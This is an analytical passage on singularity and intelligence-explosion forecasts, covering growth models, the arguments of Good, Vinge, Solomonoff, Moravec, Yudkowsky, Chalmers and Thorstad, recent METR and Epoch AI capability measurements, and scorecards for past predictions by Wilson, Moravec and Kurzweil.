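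A small model shows why. Let X be the stock of machines, including the computers that do the work of people, and let output be AX. If people reinvest a fixed share s of output, and a fixed share of the machines does research, then

dX/dt = sAX and dA/dt = cA^φX.

The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries, as in the previous section. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating shows that X eventually becomes proportional to A^(2 − φ). Putting this into the equation for technology gives

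dA/dt = sA²/(2 − φ),

which is a hyperbola.

This happens even if φ is well below 1, so that ideas are getting much harder to find, because the growing stock of artificial researchers makes up for the difficulty. The time left still depends on φ. It equals (2 − φ) divided by the growth rate of the stock of machines. For computer chips, φ was about 0.8. For the American economy as a whole, the measured fall in research productivity implies a φ of about −2.1. If the stock of machines is growing by 10 per cent a year, the time left is 12 years with the first value and 41 years with the second.

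The model assumes that doubling the machines doubles output, which is doubtful if production also needs something that machines cannot make, such as land. Suppose output is AX^(1 − λ), where λ measures the importance of the fixed input. The same calculation then gives a singularity only if λ(1 − φ) is less than 1. With φ at 0.8, this is true for any possible λ. With φ at −2.1, λ must be below about 0.32. Land's share of income is now much smaller than that, but it could rise as everything else became plentiful.

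Kendiukhov leaves the economy out. In his model, people improve AI at a constant percentage rate until it matches their intelligence, and then AI improves itself at a percentage rate proportional to its own intelligence. He uses the speed of computers to represent intelligence and assumes that it doubles every 18 months. If people start out 100 times as intelligent as machines, AI catches up in ten years and its intelligence becomes infinite just over two years later. A tenfold error in the starting ratio moves the date by only about five years. The result depends mostly on the assumption about self-improvement, however. Kendiukhov also shows that if the growth rate depends on the logarithm of the AI's intelligence, that intelligence grows as a double exponential and never becomes infinite.

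In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections to the idea that AI could greatly accelerate economic growth, including regulation, the difficulty of making AI do what people intend, and physical bottlenecks in production. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive on their own. They concluded that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly raise the growth rate about tenfold, but that the evidence did not justify high confidence.

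The bottleneck objection is that tasks that remain slow limit output. Suppose an economy consists of ten equally important tasks, all necessary, and machines do nine of them at almost no cost. If the number of people doing the tenth task stays the same, that task limits output, however fast the machines become. In a common version of the model, where tasks can replace one another, but only poorly, output rises at most tenfold. If all the displaced workers can move to the tenth task, the limit is a hundredfold.

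This rules out infinite output while any necessary task still depends on people, but the transition could still be very fast. A hundredfold rise over 30 years is growth of more than 16 per cent a year, about five times the present rate. The pace depends on how quickly the slow tasks can be automated, and on whether they include work such as clinical trials or construction, which takes time even with unlimited intelligence.

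In a paper first circulated in 2015, William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American data. In his model, growth explodes if computers and information can easily replace other inputs. Their share of the economy should then rise as they get cheaper, capital's share of income should increase, and productivity growth should accelerate. The data failed most of these tests. Productivity growth had slowed, and the trends that did point towards a singularity were too slow to bring one soon. Decades of steep falls in the price of computing had not by themselves accelerated the economy, though his data predate today's AI systems and so leave their effects untested.

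Recent models differ mainly in how easily machines can replace people. GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, links investment in computing to the share of tasks that AI can do, and feeds the extra output back into investment. It can produce growth of tens of per cent a year well before AI has taken over every task. Pascual Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed" (2025) assumes that computers can eventually do all economically valuable work. In his model, every task that would hold growth back is automated. Output then grows in line with computing power, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

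In "Past Automation and Future A.I." (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti model a much slower acceleration. They estimated from American history how much automation had added to growth, and allowed AI to automate research as well as production. Growth accelerates slowly in their model because the tasks that people still do are weak links that limit output. Modelled output is only 4 per cent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher in 2060.

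Population history cannot settle this disagreement because it includes no period in which machines could replace researchers. Jones and Tonetti's estimates come from decades in which machines took over one kind of task at a time and people moved to others. Their projection of slow acceleration is the better guide if AI takes over tasks at that pace. But if AI can learn new tasks as quickly as people can move to them, the weak links disappear and growth could be much closer to what the explosive models predict.

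## From accelerating change to an intelligence explosion

The models in which money buys artificial researchers build on a simpler argument that I. J. Good made in the 1960s. He argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off runaway improvement, as machines designed still better machines. His argument did not depend on economic assumptions or historical trends. Later writers gradually based the singularity forecast more on this feedback and less on the shrinking gaps between milestones, although most still mentioned both.

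### Good's ultraintelligent machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

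Good's argument does not depend on how fast technology advanced in the past, or on whether that progress accelerated. One weakness is that each new machine might be only slightly better than the one before, or take longer to design. Another is that Good compared the machine with a single person, while it takes thousands of specialists to design a modern computer. A machine slightly better than the best engineer would at first be like one more engineer, and the explosion would have to wait until there were many copies or a much better model. Good thought this wait would be short, because a machine of ordinary human ability could be made ultraintelligent at about double the cost.

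Good did use history in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which argued from the pace of evolution that the last steps to human-level intelligence should be easy. The last tripling of our ancestors' brains took less than a thousandth of the history of life, so he reasoned that the difficult part is building something as capable as an ape. This is a small version of the acceleration argument, since it treats a short gap as a sign of an easy step. But engineers have not followed evolution's order. Computers could play good chess decades before they could reliably recognize a cat, so evolution's quick progress from apes to humans is a poor guide to how much work engineers would have left after matching an ape. In any case, the estimate only affects when the first machine arrives, not the explosion that would follow.

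### Vinge and the hardware trend

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave Good's runaway process its present name, the singularity. In a January 1983 piece in *Omni*, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity". He compared it to the centre of a black hole. He thought it already troubled novelists, because a story set more than a century ahead now needed an intervening nuclear war to keep the world intelligible.

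Like Ulam's remark about von Neumann, this is mainly about the limits of foresight, but Vinge later explained how his view differed from von Neumann's. By his account, von Neumann meant that ordinary technological progress would become so advanced that nobody could know what came next. Vinge thought the future would be unknowable fundamentally because technology would create something smarter than human beings.

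Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, began by calling the acceleration of technological progress "the central feature of this century". This opening resembles Wilson's argument, but Vinge's soon diverges. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, computer networks together with their users, close links between a person and a machine, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve", and he based his predicted date mainly on that curve. Computer power with a constant doubling time eventually reaches any given level, so this argument does not require the doubling time to shrink.

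In Vinge's argument, acceleration begins only after the first superhuman intelligence exists. He expected that intelligence to drive progress faster, including progress towards still more intelligent successors. The best analogy he could find was evolution. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection can test variants in the world, but people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run the same simulations faster still. The analogy gives a reason for the speed-up without relying on the spacing of milestones. Even without the analogy, Vinge could still support his date with the hardware trend and the runaway with Good's argument.

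Vinge also described what he would expect to see if he were wrong, which few writers on acceleration have done. At a workshop in 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more than people believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every two years, parity would be 20 years away on the most optimistic view and 66 on the most pessimistic. But Vinge thought that in the pessimistic case the trend might fail before then. Hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design, and nothing would ever "wake up".

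Clock speeds stalled in 2004 because of heat, and the parallel chips that followed later proved well suited to neural networks. Vinge's warning sign had therefore appeared in one measure of hardware, but without the cause or consequence he had predicted. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he still assumed a few more decades of exponential improvement in computing and concluded that this would lead to minds beyond the human level.

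### Solomonoff's growing research community

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s, wrote equations for the feedback. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) separated three things that Good had not distinguished: a machine with roughly one person's problem-solving ability, a machine equal to the whole community of computer scientists, and a machine many times more capable than that community. His model covers the last step.

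Let c be the size of the research community, artificial members included, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units that would buy a second community in one year at the starting price. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The first equation means that a given budget adds more researchers as computers get cheaper. The second makes the percentage rate of improvement in computers proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community by itself doubled computing power per dollar every four years, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives x in terms of c, and then

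dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Once c is large, the square dominates and the community grows hyperbolically. It becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R, however small:

| Spending R | Years until c becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 |

Solomonoff's own figures are about a tenth of a year higher. A hundredfold cut in spending lengthens the wait by a factor of less than five. His main case was R = 0.1, in which 10 million dollars a year goes to machines at a time when a full artificial community costs 100 million. Growth is slow for most of the period. The community takes 5.3 years to double and nearly ten to grow tenfold, and it reaches a hundred times its original size about six weeks before the equations give an infinite size. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he considered a hundredfold increase very likely.

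The model needs a past exponential trend to continue, and he conceded that, beyond the technologies already in sight, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". The model does not need growth to have accelerated in the past. If the research community stays the same size, the model's doubling time is constant.

The second equation is doubtful because, like Kurzweil's, it implies that the growth of research on chips should have shortened the doubling time of transistor density, which in fact stayed the same. It can be corrected as Kurzweil's was, by dividing the right-hand side by x^(1 − φ), where φ is below 1 if each advance makes the next one harder. The model still reaches infinity as long as φ is above zero. With the value estimated for chips, 0.8, it does so after about 15 years instead of 11. With the value for the American economy as a whole, −2.1, it never does, and growth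 slows down even as artificial researchers multiply. The requirement that φ be above zero is stricter than the condition in the economic models of the previous section, because Solomonoff kept spending fixed, while in those models the extra output paid for more and more machines.

He added two afterthoughts that partly cancel out. The hardware for one human-level mind might cost three to ten times more than he had estimated. But a community of artificial scientists might need far less hardware than he had assumed, because the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while human scientists have to talk to each other.

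### Moravec and the takeover from genes

The roboticist Hans Moravec made more use of the evolutionary story than Good, Vinge or Solomonoff. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described how human beings came to depend on knowledge stored outside their genes, first in nervous systems and then in libraries and computers. Printing made this cultural information flow faster, and he thought it therefore evolved faster. He predicted what he called a genetic takeover, which would leave human DNA "out of a job". Machines would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next.

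His timetable came from a separate argument about computing power. A description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's site cites a trillion-fold increase in computing power since the end of the nineteenth century and a forty-year schedule for matching the brain. In his later essay *The Age of Robots*, Moravec explained how he estimated the computing power needed. He compared the retina's circuits for detecting edges and motion with computer vision programs, and found that a billion computations a second would do the same work. He then scaled this up to the whole brain and got ten trillion a second, equivalent to ten thousand supercomputers of the time.

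Moravec wrote that computing had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a ten-thousandfold increase takes about 27 years and a trillionfold increase takes eighty, so his long-term and recent figures describe the same exponential, with a doubling time of two years. His forecast of human-level machines therefore does not rely on any increase in that rate.

The argument assumes that intelligence comes with computing power. In an exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that if progress in some fields depends on knowledge, there is no particular reason for AI's abilities in those fields to follow the available computing power. Moravec answered, among other things, that AI researchers had not had more computing power for much of the period in question. If so, their slow progress did not test his claim. Later events favoured Moravec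 more than Hanson. AI improved enormously once researchers trained neural networks with far more computation, though they also needed better methods and huge amounts of data.

The evolutionary story adds a comparison of the channels through which information spreads. A useful gene spreads over many generations, a useful idea can spread in weeks, and a machine can copy what it has learned to another machine in seconds. This is a good reason to expect machine culture to change faster than human culture, whichever milestones one chooses. But fast copying does not imply fast discovery, and two changes of channel are too few to establish a date or a rate for a third. A newer defence of the evolutionary pattern, such as *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025), has to supply a rule for determining that date or rate if the pattern is to add anything to Good's argument.

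### Three schools of thought

By the 2000s, writers were using "singularity" for several of these ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on AI, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much stronger one. He belonged to the third school.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies, AI included, fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler |
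| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before | Nobody can predict what happens after that, because it would take a mind at least as smart | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away quickly and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good, Yudkowsky |

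The core claims support each other, since someone who thinks that technology speeds up its own development has a reason to think that better minds would help create still better ones. But the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law past the first smarter-than-human AI to predict the state of computing in 2099. The strong event horizon claim implies that no such prediction is possible, while the strong explosion claim implies that progress would be much faster than predicted, because machines thinking at the speed of transistors would by then be doing the research. These two claims also conflict with each other, because the explosion claim, that the runaway will be fast and end in superintelligence, is itself a prediction about what smarter minds will do.

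The strong event horizon claim is the hardest of the three to believe. Yudkowsky illustrates it by saying that only a player as good as the chess computer Deep Blue could predict its moves. But any beginner can predict that Deep Blue will win. People may likewise be able to foresee some of what a superior intelligence will achieve without foreseeing how.

This division is awkward for forecasts that combine a historical curve with an intelligence explosion, as Kurzweil's do. If Good was right, the curve stops applying when the explosion begins, which is the moment that interests people most. At best, forecasters can use the curve to estimate when the first ultraintelligent machine will be ready.

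### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission triggers on average k more. Suppose each improvement in an AI leads to k further improvements of similar size. If k is below 1, one initial improvement leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) before the process dies out, which is ten at k = 0.9 and a hundred at k = 0.99. If k is above 1, the process sustains itself but can still be slow. At k = 1.01, the number of new improvements per round doubles only every 70 rounds, which takes nearly six years if a round takes a month. An explosion in Yudkowsky's sense therefore needs short rounds and a k that stays above 1 as the easy improvements run out.

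Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the intelligence explosion as a question about returns on cognitive reinvestment: if an AI uses its intellectual work to build a better or faster AI, how much more intellectual work results? Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the evolution of human ancestors, Moore's law and the history of chess programs. He presented the subject as an open problem and proposed that people on each side write down the return curves they believe in, so that others can check them against the record.

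Evidence from human ancestors can bear on an intelligence explosion without relying on shrinking gaps between events. Natural selection did not get better at improving brains as brains grew. If each further gain in intelligence had needed far more selection than the last, brain growth should have slowed early, yet it continued until brains had tripled in size. That suggests returns did not fall steeply over this range. But the growth then stopped, perhaps because large brains need a lot of energy and make birth difficult, and selection for intelligence may have varied over the period. Human observers also have to descend from a lineage in which intelligence kept being useful, a bias that Yudkowsky discussed in a separate section.

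Human engineers sustained Moore's law for decades with brains that ran at the same speed in 2000 as in 1970. If the engineers had been software running on the chips they were designing, each doubling in speed would have shortened the time until the next.

### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called this second idea a "speed explosion" and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion. He quoted a version that Yudkowsky had published in 1996. If human-level programs design the computers, and computing speed doubles every two years of the programs' own time, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. The geometric series here follows from an assumed mechanism instead of a list of past events. Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky later gave up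 both this argument and the date he had drawn from hardware trends.

Suppose the two explosions combine, so that each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, with a day and a half left before the infinity, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only 2.6 times as intelligent, so nearly all of the gain is in speed. Vinge had doubted how much speed alone could do, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

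Chalmers's own argument concerns intelligence. He used AI for machines at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for machines more intelligent than any person, and AI++ for machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
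4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line holds only if there are no "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so the timing is cautious by the standards of this literature.

For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to imitate it closely on other hardware, and that the imitation would behave intelligently. The second premise depends on an "extendible method", which Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) discuss, following Chalmers. This is a way of making AI that people can improve further, for example with better programs or more computing power. A method that could only copy existing brains would produce AI but not AI+.

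The intelligence explosion depends on the third premise. Prinz (2012) restated the support for this premise as a simple induction: if machines can reach intelligence of degree n, they can eventually reach degree n + 1, and this seems true for any n. This induction is too weak to establish an explosion, because the gains could shrink. If the first machine improves on its designers by 10 per cent, the next improves on it by 5 per cent, the next by 2.5 per cent and so on, every machine is more intelligent than its predecessor, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the original designers. Chalmers therefore relied on a "proportionality thesis" that whenever a designer's intelligence rises, its skill at building intelligent machines rises in at least the same proportion.

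He made almost no use of accelerating change. He thought software was the biggest bottleneck in AI, so extrapolating hardware was a poor guide. His second premise keeps a little of the older argument. He wrote that the way computer technology "always advances" makes it natural to expect AI+ soon after AI, which appeals to past progress but not to accelerating progress.

### Thorstad's objections and some replies

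In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) granted for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubted the growth that is supposed to follow. He gave five reasons: a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, physical resources are limited, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

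Chalmers defended proportionality with the example of Alan Turing, who was only modestly better at design than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objected that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections are right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little support.

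Thorstad argued that ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, just as fish get harder to catch once the foolish ones are gone from a pond. For example, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. He argued that replacing human researchers with machines does not help, because the problems themselves get harder.

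Even if each idea takes longer to find, more researchers can keep up the total rate of discovery, and in an intelligence explosion the number of researchers grows with the discoveries. In the corrected version of Solomonoff's model, the explosion still happens at φ = 0.8, where ideas get steadily harder to find, but not at φ = −2.1. Thorstad acknowledged that some models of explosive growth include falling research productivity. The dispute is therefore about how much productivity falls, and his examples establish only that it does.

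Thorstad also cited surveys in which exponentially more computation brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so steady gains in rating mean exponential growth in the odds of winning. A feedback depends on how much faster research goes, which neither ratings nor odds measure directly. Thorstad had a stronger argument when he asked for a definition of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

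Thorstad also required faster growth than Chalmers's argument does. He remarked that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he thought too slow for the explosion most authors describe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does need much faster growth, since his 2014 model reaches infinity after 18 months. But twenty years is within Chalmers's "decades", and a thousandfold rise over that time would be an enormous change on any reasonable scale.

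Bottlenecks may matter more. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires only training new models, whereas chip production requires new factories. If software improvements alone cannot sustain the explosion, software and chip technology together might. A bottleneck in one loop would then slow the explosion to the speed of the next loop, and only a bottleneck common to all three would stop it.

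### What measurements of AI show

Some of this can now be measured. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Growth before 2024 must have been slower than the 196-day figure suggests, because that figure includes the recent models.

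The acceleration argument predicts this kind of shrinking doubling time, but the size of the change is uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Lowering the latest values by that much would add only a few days to the 89-day figure. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a longer doubling time of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). METR's current tasks also cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Its series therefore cannot show whether the doubling time has kept shrinking in 2026.

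Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score and has not reached a ceiling in the same way. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its data show a rise of about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. So progress on this index sped up once and has been roughly steady since, whereas a self-sustaining feedback loop should produce repeated speed-ups. The pattern is much like the broken exponential that fitted the history of computing as well as Kurzweil's curve did.

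AI research by machines can hardly have caused the speed-up on Epoch AI's index, which came in 2024, before AI was doing much of the work of building AI. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026, but only a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Larger budgets and new training methods are more likely causes of the speed-up. Since 2024 the share of automated work has risen steeply while the index has kept about the same slope, although research done in the summer of 2026 may not yet have reached released models.

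Anthropic's own figures show the same mismatch. In September 2026 it reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. These ratings are not independent, because Anthropic's own models made them. Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of development. The two results are compatible, because extensive automation can produce only a modest speed-up. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would mean removing half of the work. This is only a rough guide, since the share of work that Claude leads is not the same as a share of working time.

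In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues examined whether such a feedback sustains itself. AI that makes research 1.35 times as fast produces its successor sooner, but for the feedback to continue, the successor must add more than the first one did, after allowing for harder problems and for rising budgets that would have sped up research anyway. Company-wide figures combine these effects. A cleaner test would hold computing power and the number of human researchers fixed and measure whether each new model shortens the time to the next.

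Some forecasts don't depend on acceleration. In a paper that Exame reported on in September 2026, more than 20 researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. A three-month project is about 500 working hours, which is five doublings up from 16 hours. AI would reach that length in late 2027 at four months per doubling, or in early 2029 at seven. A constant doubling time is enough if it lasts and if success on METR's tasks, which are mostly well-defined software problems, carries over to research.

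The next few years can provide evidence for or against Good's claim about feedback from machines doing research, but almost none about the pattern going back to the first cells. METR's series covers seven years, and AI would have the same effect on research in those years whether the gaps between eukaryotes, mammals and writing followed a law or reflected how people chose the milestones. A stall in AI progress would not change the dates of the earlier milestones. Believers in the law of acceleration would see an intelligence explosion as their next milestone, but Good predicted one without using any of the earlier ones.

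## How the dated forecasts have turned out

Many of the dates that writers inferred from accelerating change have now passed or are close. Wilson's forecasts covered 1980 to 2020. His main forecast was that those 40 years would change human life more than the previous 4,000 had, and he called it "perfectly safe".

### Wilson's forty years

Whether the main forecast came true depends on the measure. Wilson was right about world output, which roughly tripled between 1980 and 2020 and so grew by about twice the level it had taken all of history to reach. He was wrong about world population, which rose by about 3.5 billion, compared with roughly 4.4 billion in the previous 4,000 years. He was also wrong about life expectancy, which had risen from perhaps 30 years to just over 60 by 1980 and then gained only about another ten. The forecast holds for any quantity that grows steadily by at least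 1.75 per cent a year, because such a quantity doubles within 40 years.

Wilson's narrower forecasts are easier to mark.

| Forecast | His grounds | Position in 2020 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computers sweep the United States by 1984 | Comparison with television | 8% of homes in 1984, about half in 2000, nearly all by 2020 | Met, but late |
| Longevity pills by 1995 | Number of scientists at work; "only a guess" | No drug proven to slow human ageing | Missed |
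| Cities in space | Space factories will need workers, and workers will want families | One space station with a handful of crew | Missed |
| Solar power satellites | Scarcer oil, constant sunlight in orbit | None | Missed |
| Human cloning | None given | Cloned embryos, no confirmed birth | Partly met |
| Drugs that permanently raise intelligence | Poll of scientists, 1977 | None | Missed |
| Artificial sight for the blind | Same poll | Implants that give crude vision to a few patients | Partly met |
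| A cure for cancer | Same poll | Some cancers usually curable, many not | Partly met |
| An end to starvation | A target of 1995 set by Fuller and the self-help teacher Werner Erhard | About 700 million people undernourished | Missed |

The most accurate forecast was the one closest to an extrapolation. Wilson remembered that almost nobody in America had a television when he entered high school in 1946 and that almost everybody had one by 1950, and he expected home computers to spread as quickly. Only about 9 per cent of American homes actually had a television in 1950, so the 8 per cent with a computer in 1984 was close to television's real share, though far below the share he remembered. Computers then spread more slowly than television had, reaching half of American homes in 2000, whereas television had reached half by 1954.

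None of the other dates came from the law of acceleration or any other calculation. The forecast of cities in space depended on factories in space, which nobody built. Wilson expected the factories because an engineer had estimated that 10¹⁰⁰ technical processes, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, would be cheaper or more efficient in orbit. Some of Wilson's enthusiasm came from other people. In the 1977 poll, most of the scientists expected intelligence drugs, artificial sight and a cure for cancer within 20 years, and Wilson cautiously allowed 40.

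He was also wrong about which kind of solar power would succeed. He dismissed ground-based panels because they work for half the day at best, but their price fell by about 99 per cent over the 40 years his forecast covered.

### Vinge, Solomonoff and Moravec

Forecasters of machine intelligence could extrapolate from a measured quantity, the power or price of computers. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he gave fixed dates that would not recede as time passed. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He kept the same window in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a talk to AI researchers, and it has four years left.

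Vinge's description of the approach to the singularity has held up better than most predictions in this field. He expected the software to need many false starts, and thinking machines to arrive only after hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He also imagined researchers surprised by their own success, protesting that they "were just tweaking some parameters". Something similar happened around 2020, when researchers made an existing language model design much larger and the models gained abilities that nobody had programmed into them.

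In 1985, Solomonoff forecast waiting times instead of dates. He allowed 1 to 50 years for a general theory of problem solving, and 5 to 10 more for machines that could improve themselves and read almost any English text. A machine with human ability in fields such as mathematics would follow after "a few years". Another ten years would bring machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists, and about 11 more would bring machines many times more capable. If "a few" means three to ten, the last stage falls between 2015 and 2076, so the forecast is very unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Solomonoff also estimated when the hardware would be cheap enough, which puts the last stage in about 2036.

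He was far too cautious in assuming that the cost of computing would halve every four years, or fall a thousandfold in 40. A dollar bought fewer than 200 calculations a second on the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 and at least 50 billion on the graphics processors of 2023, though the newer figure is for less precise arithmetic. If hardware had been the only obstacle, his machines would have arrived decades early. Computers can now read English about as well as he hoped, but they got there without the general theory he considered the critical bottleneck. He was right that they would have to learn the language, because programming every shade of meaning by hand would be too laborious.

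Moravec was the most accurate of the three about hardware. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the brain's ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he reported that Virginia Tech had reached ten trillion with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. By 2017, a $700 graphics card could match that speed, again with less precision.

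The same essay describes how his estimates had changed. In 1974 he thought that a trillion operations a second would be enough, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in ten years. He raised the requirement to ten trillion in the 1980s and to 100 trillion in the 1990s, because he had started scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. The last change hardly affected his date, because the price of computing had begun to fall faster than he had assumed. He still expected a $1,000 machine to be powerful enough by about 2030. Graphics processors reached roughly that level in 2023.

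Cheap hardware did not bring robots with human abilities. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected person-sized robots with the mental abilities of a lizard to be dusting and taking out the rubbish by 2010, and robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by 2010, but general household robots were not. His estimates covered the computing needed to run a mind, but not to train one. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would take about a thousand years on a machine that performs ten trillion operations a second.

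### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil has the longest record, because his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked his own predictions for 2009. He counted 147 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 per cent that he and his admirers often quote.

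Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organized independent counts of how Ray Kurzweil's predictions turned out. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), nine volunteers and a separate group from the volunteering site Youtopia rated 172 predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 predictions for 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results, which add up to slightly over 100 per cent because of rounding.

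| Judges | Year predicted | Number of predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 14%, most of it "partially correct" |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil and his judges disagree partly because they read words such as "common" differently. He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned iPods to their blouses. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers, which let him say that most portable computers had no keyboard. A reader in 1999 would hardly have taken the predictions that way. Kurzweil complained, fairly, that critics picked out a few failures and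 ignored the rest of his predictions, but this does not apply to Armstrong's counts, which covered whole lists.

He was also flexible about timing. In 2010 he argued that some predictions only a few years from coming true were essentially correct, because the book made predictions for decades rather than exact years. Yet he told Fortune (2017) that 78 per cent had been correct "exactly to the year". That figure represents the 115 predictions he rated entirely correct. He had checked whether each was true by the end of 2009, so one that came true in 2003 would also have counted. In the same interview he admitted that he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009. Driverless taxis opened to the general public in Phoenix in 2020.

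The count also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil had earlier claimed that 102 of 108 were correct, but he later counted 147 for the same year, and Armstrong counted 172. For example, Armstrong's list has one prediction that intelligent roads are in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and another that local roads are still mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for one of the two by predicting that most local roads would not change.

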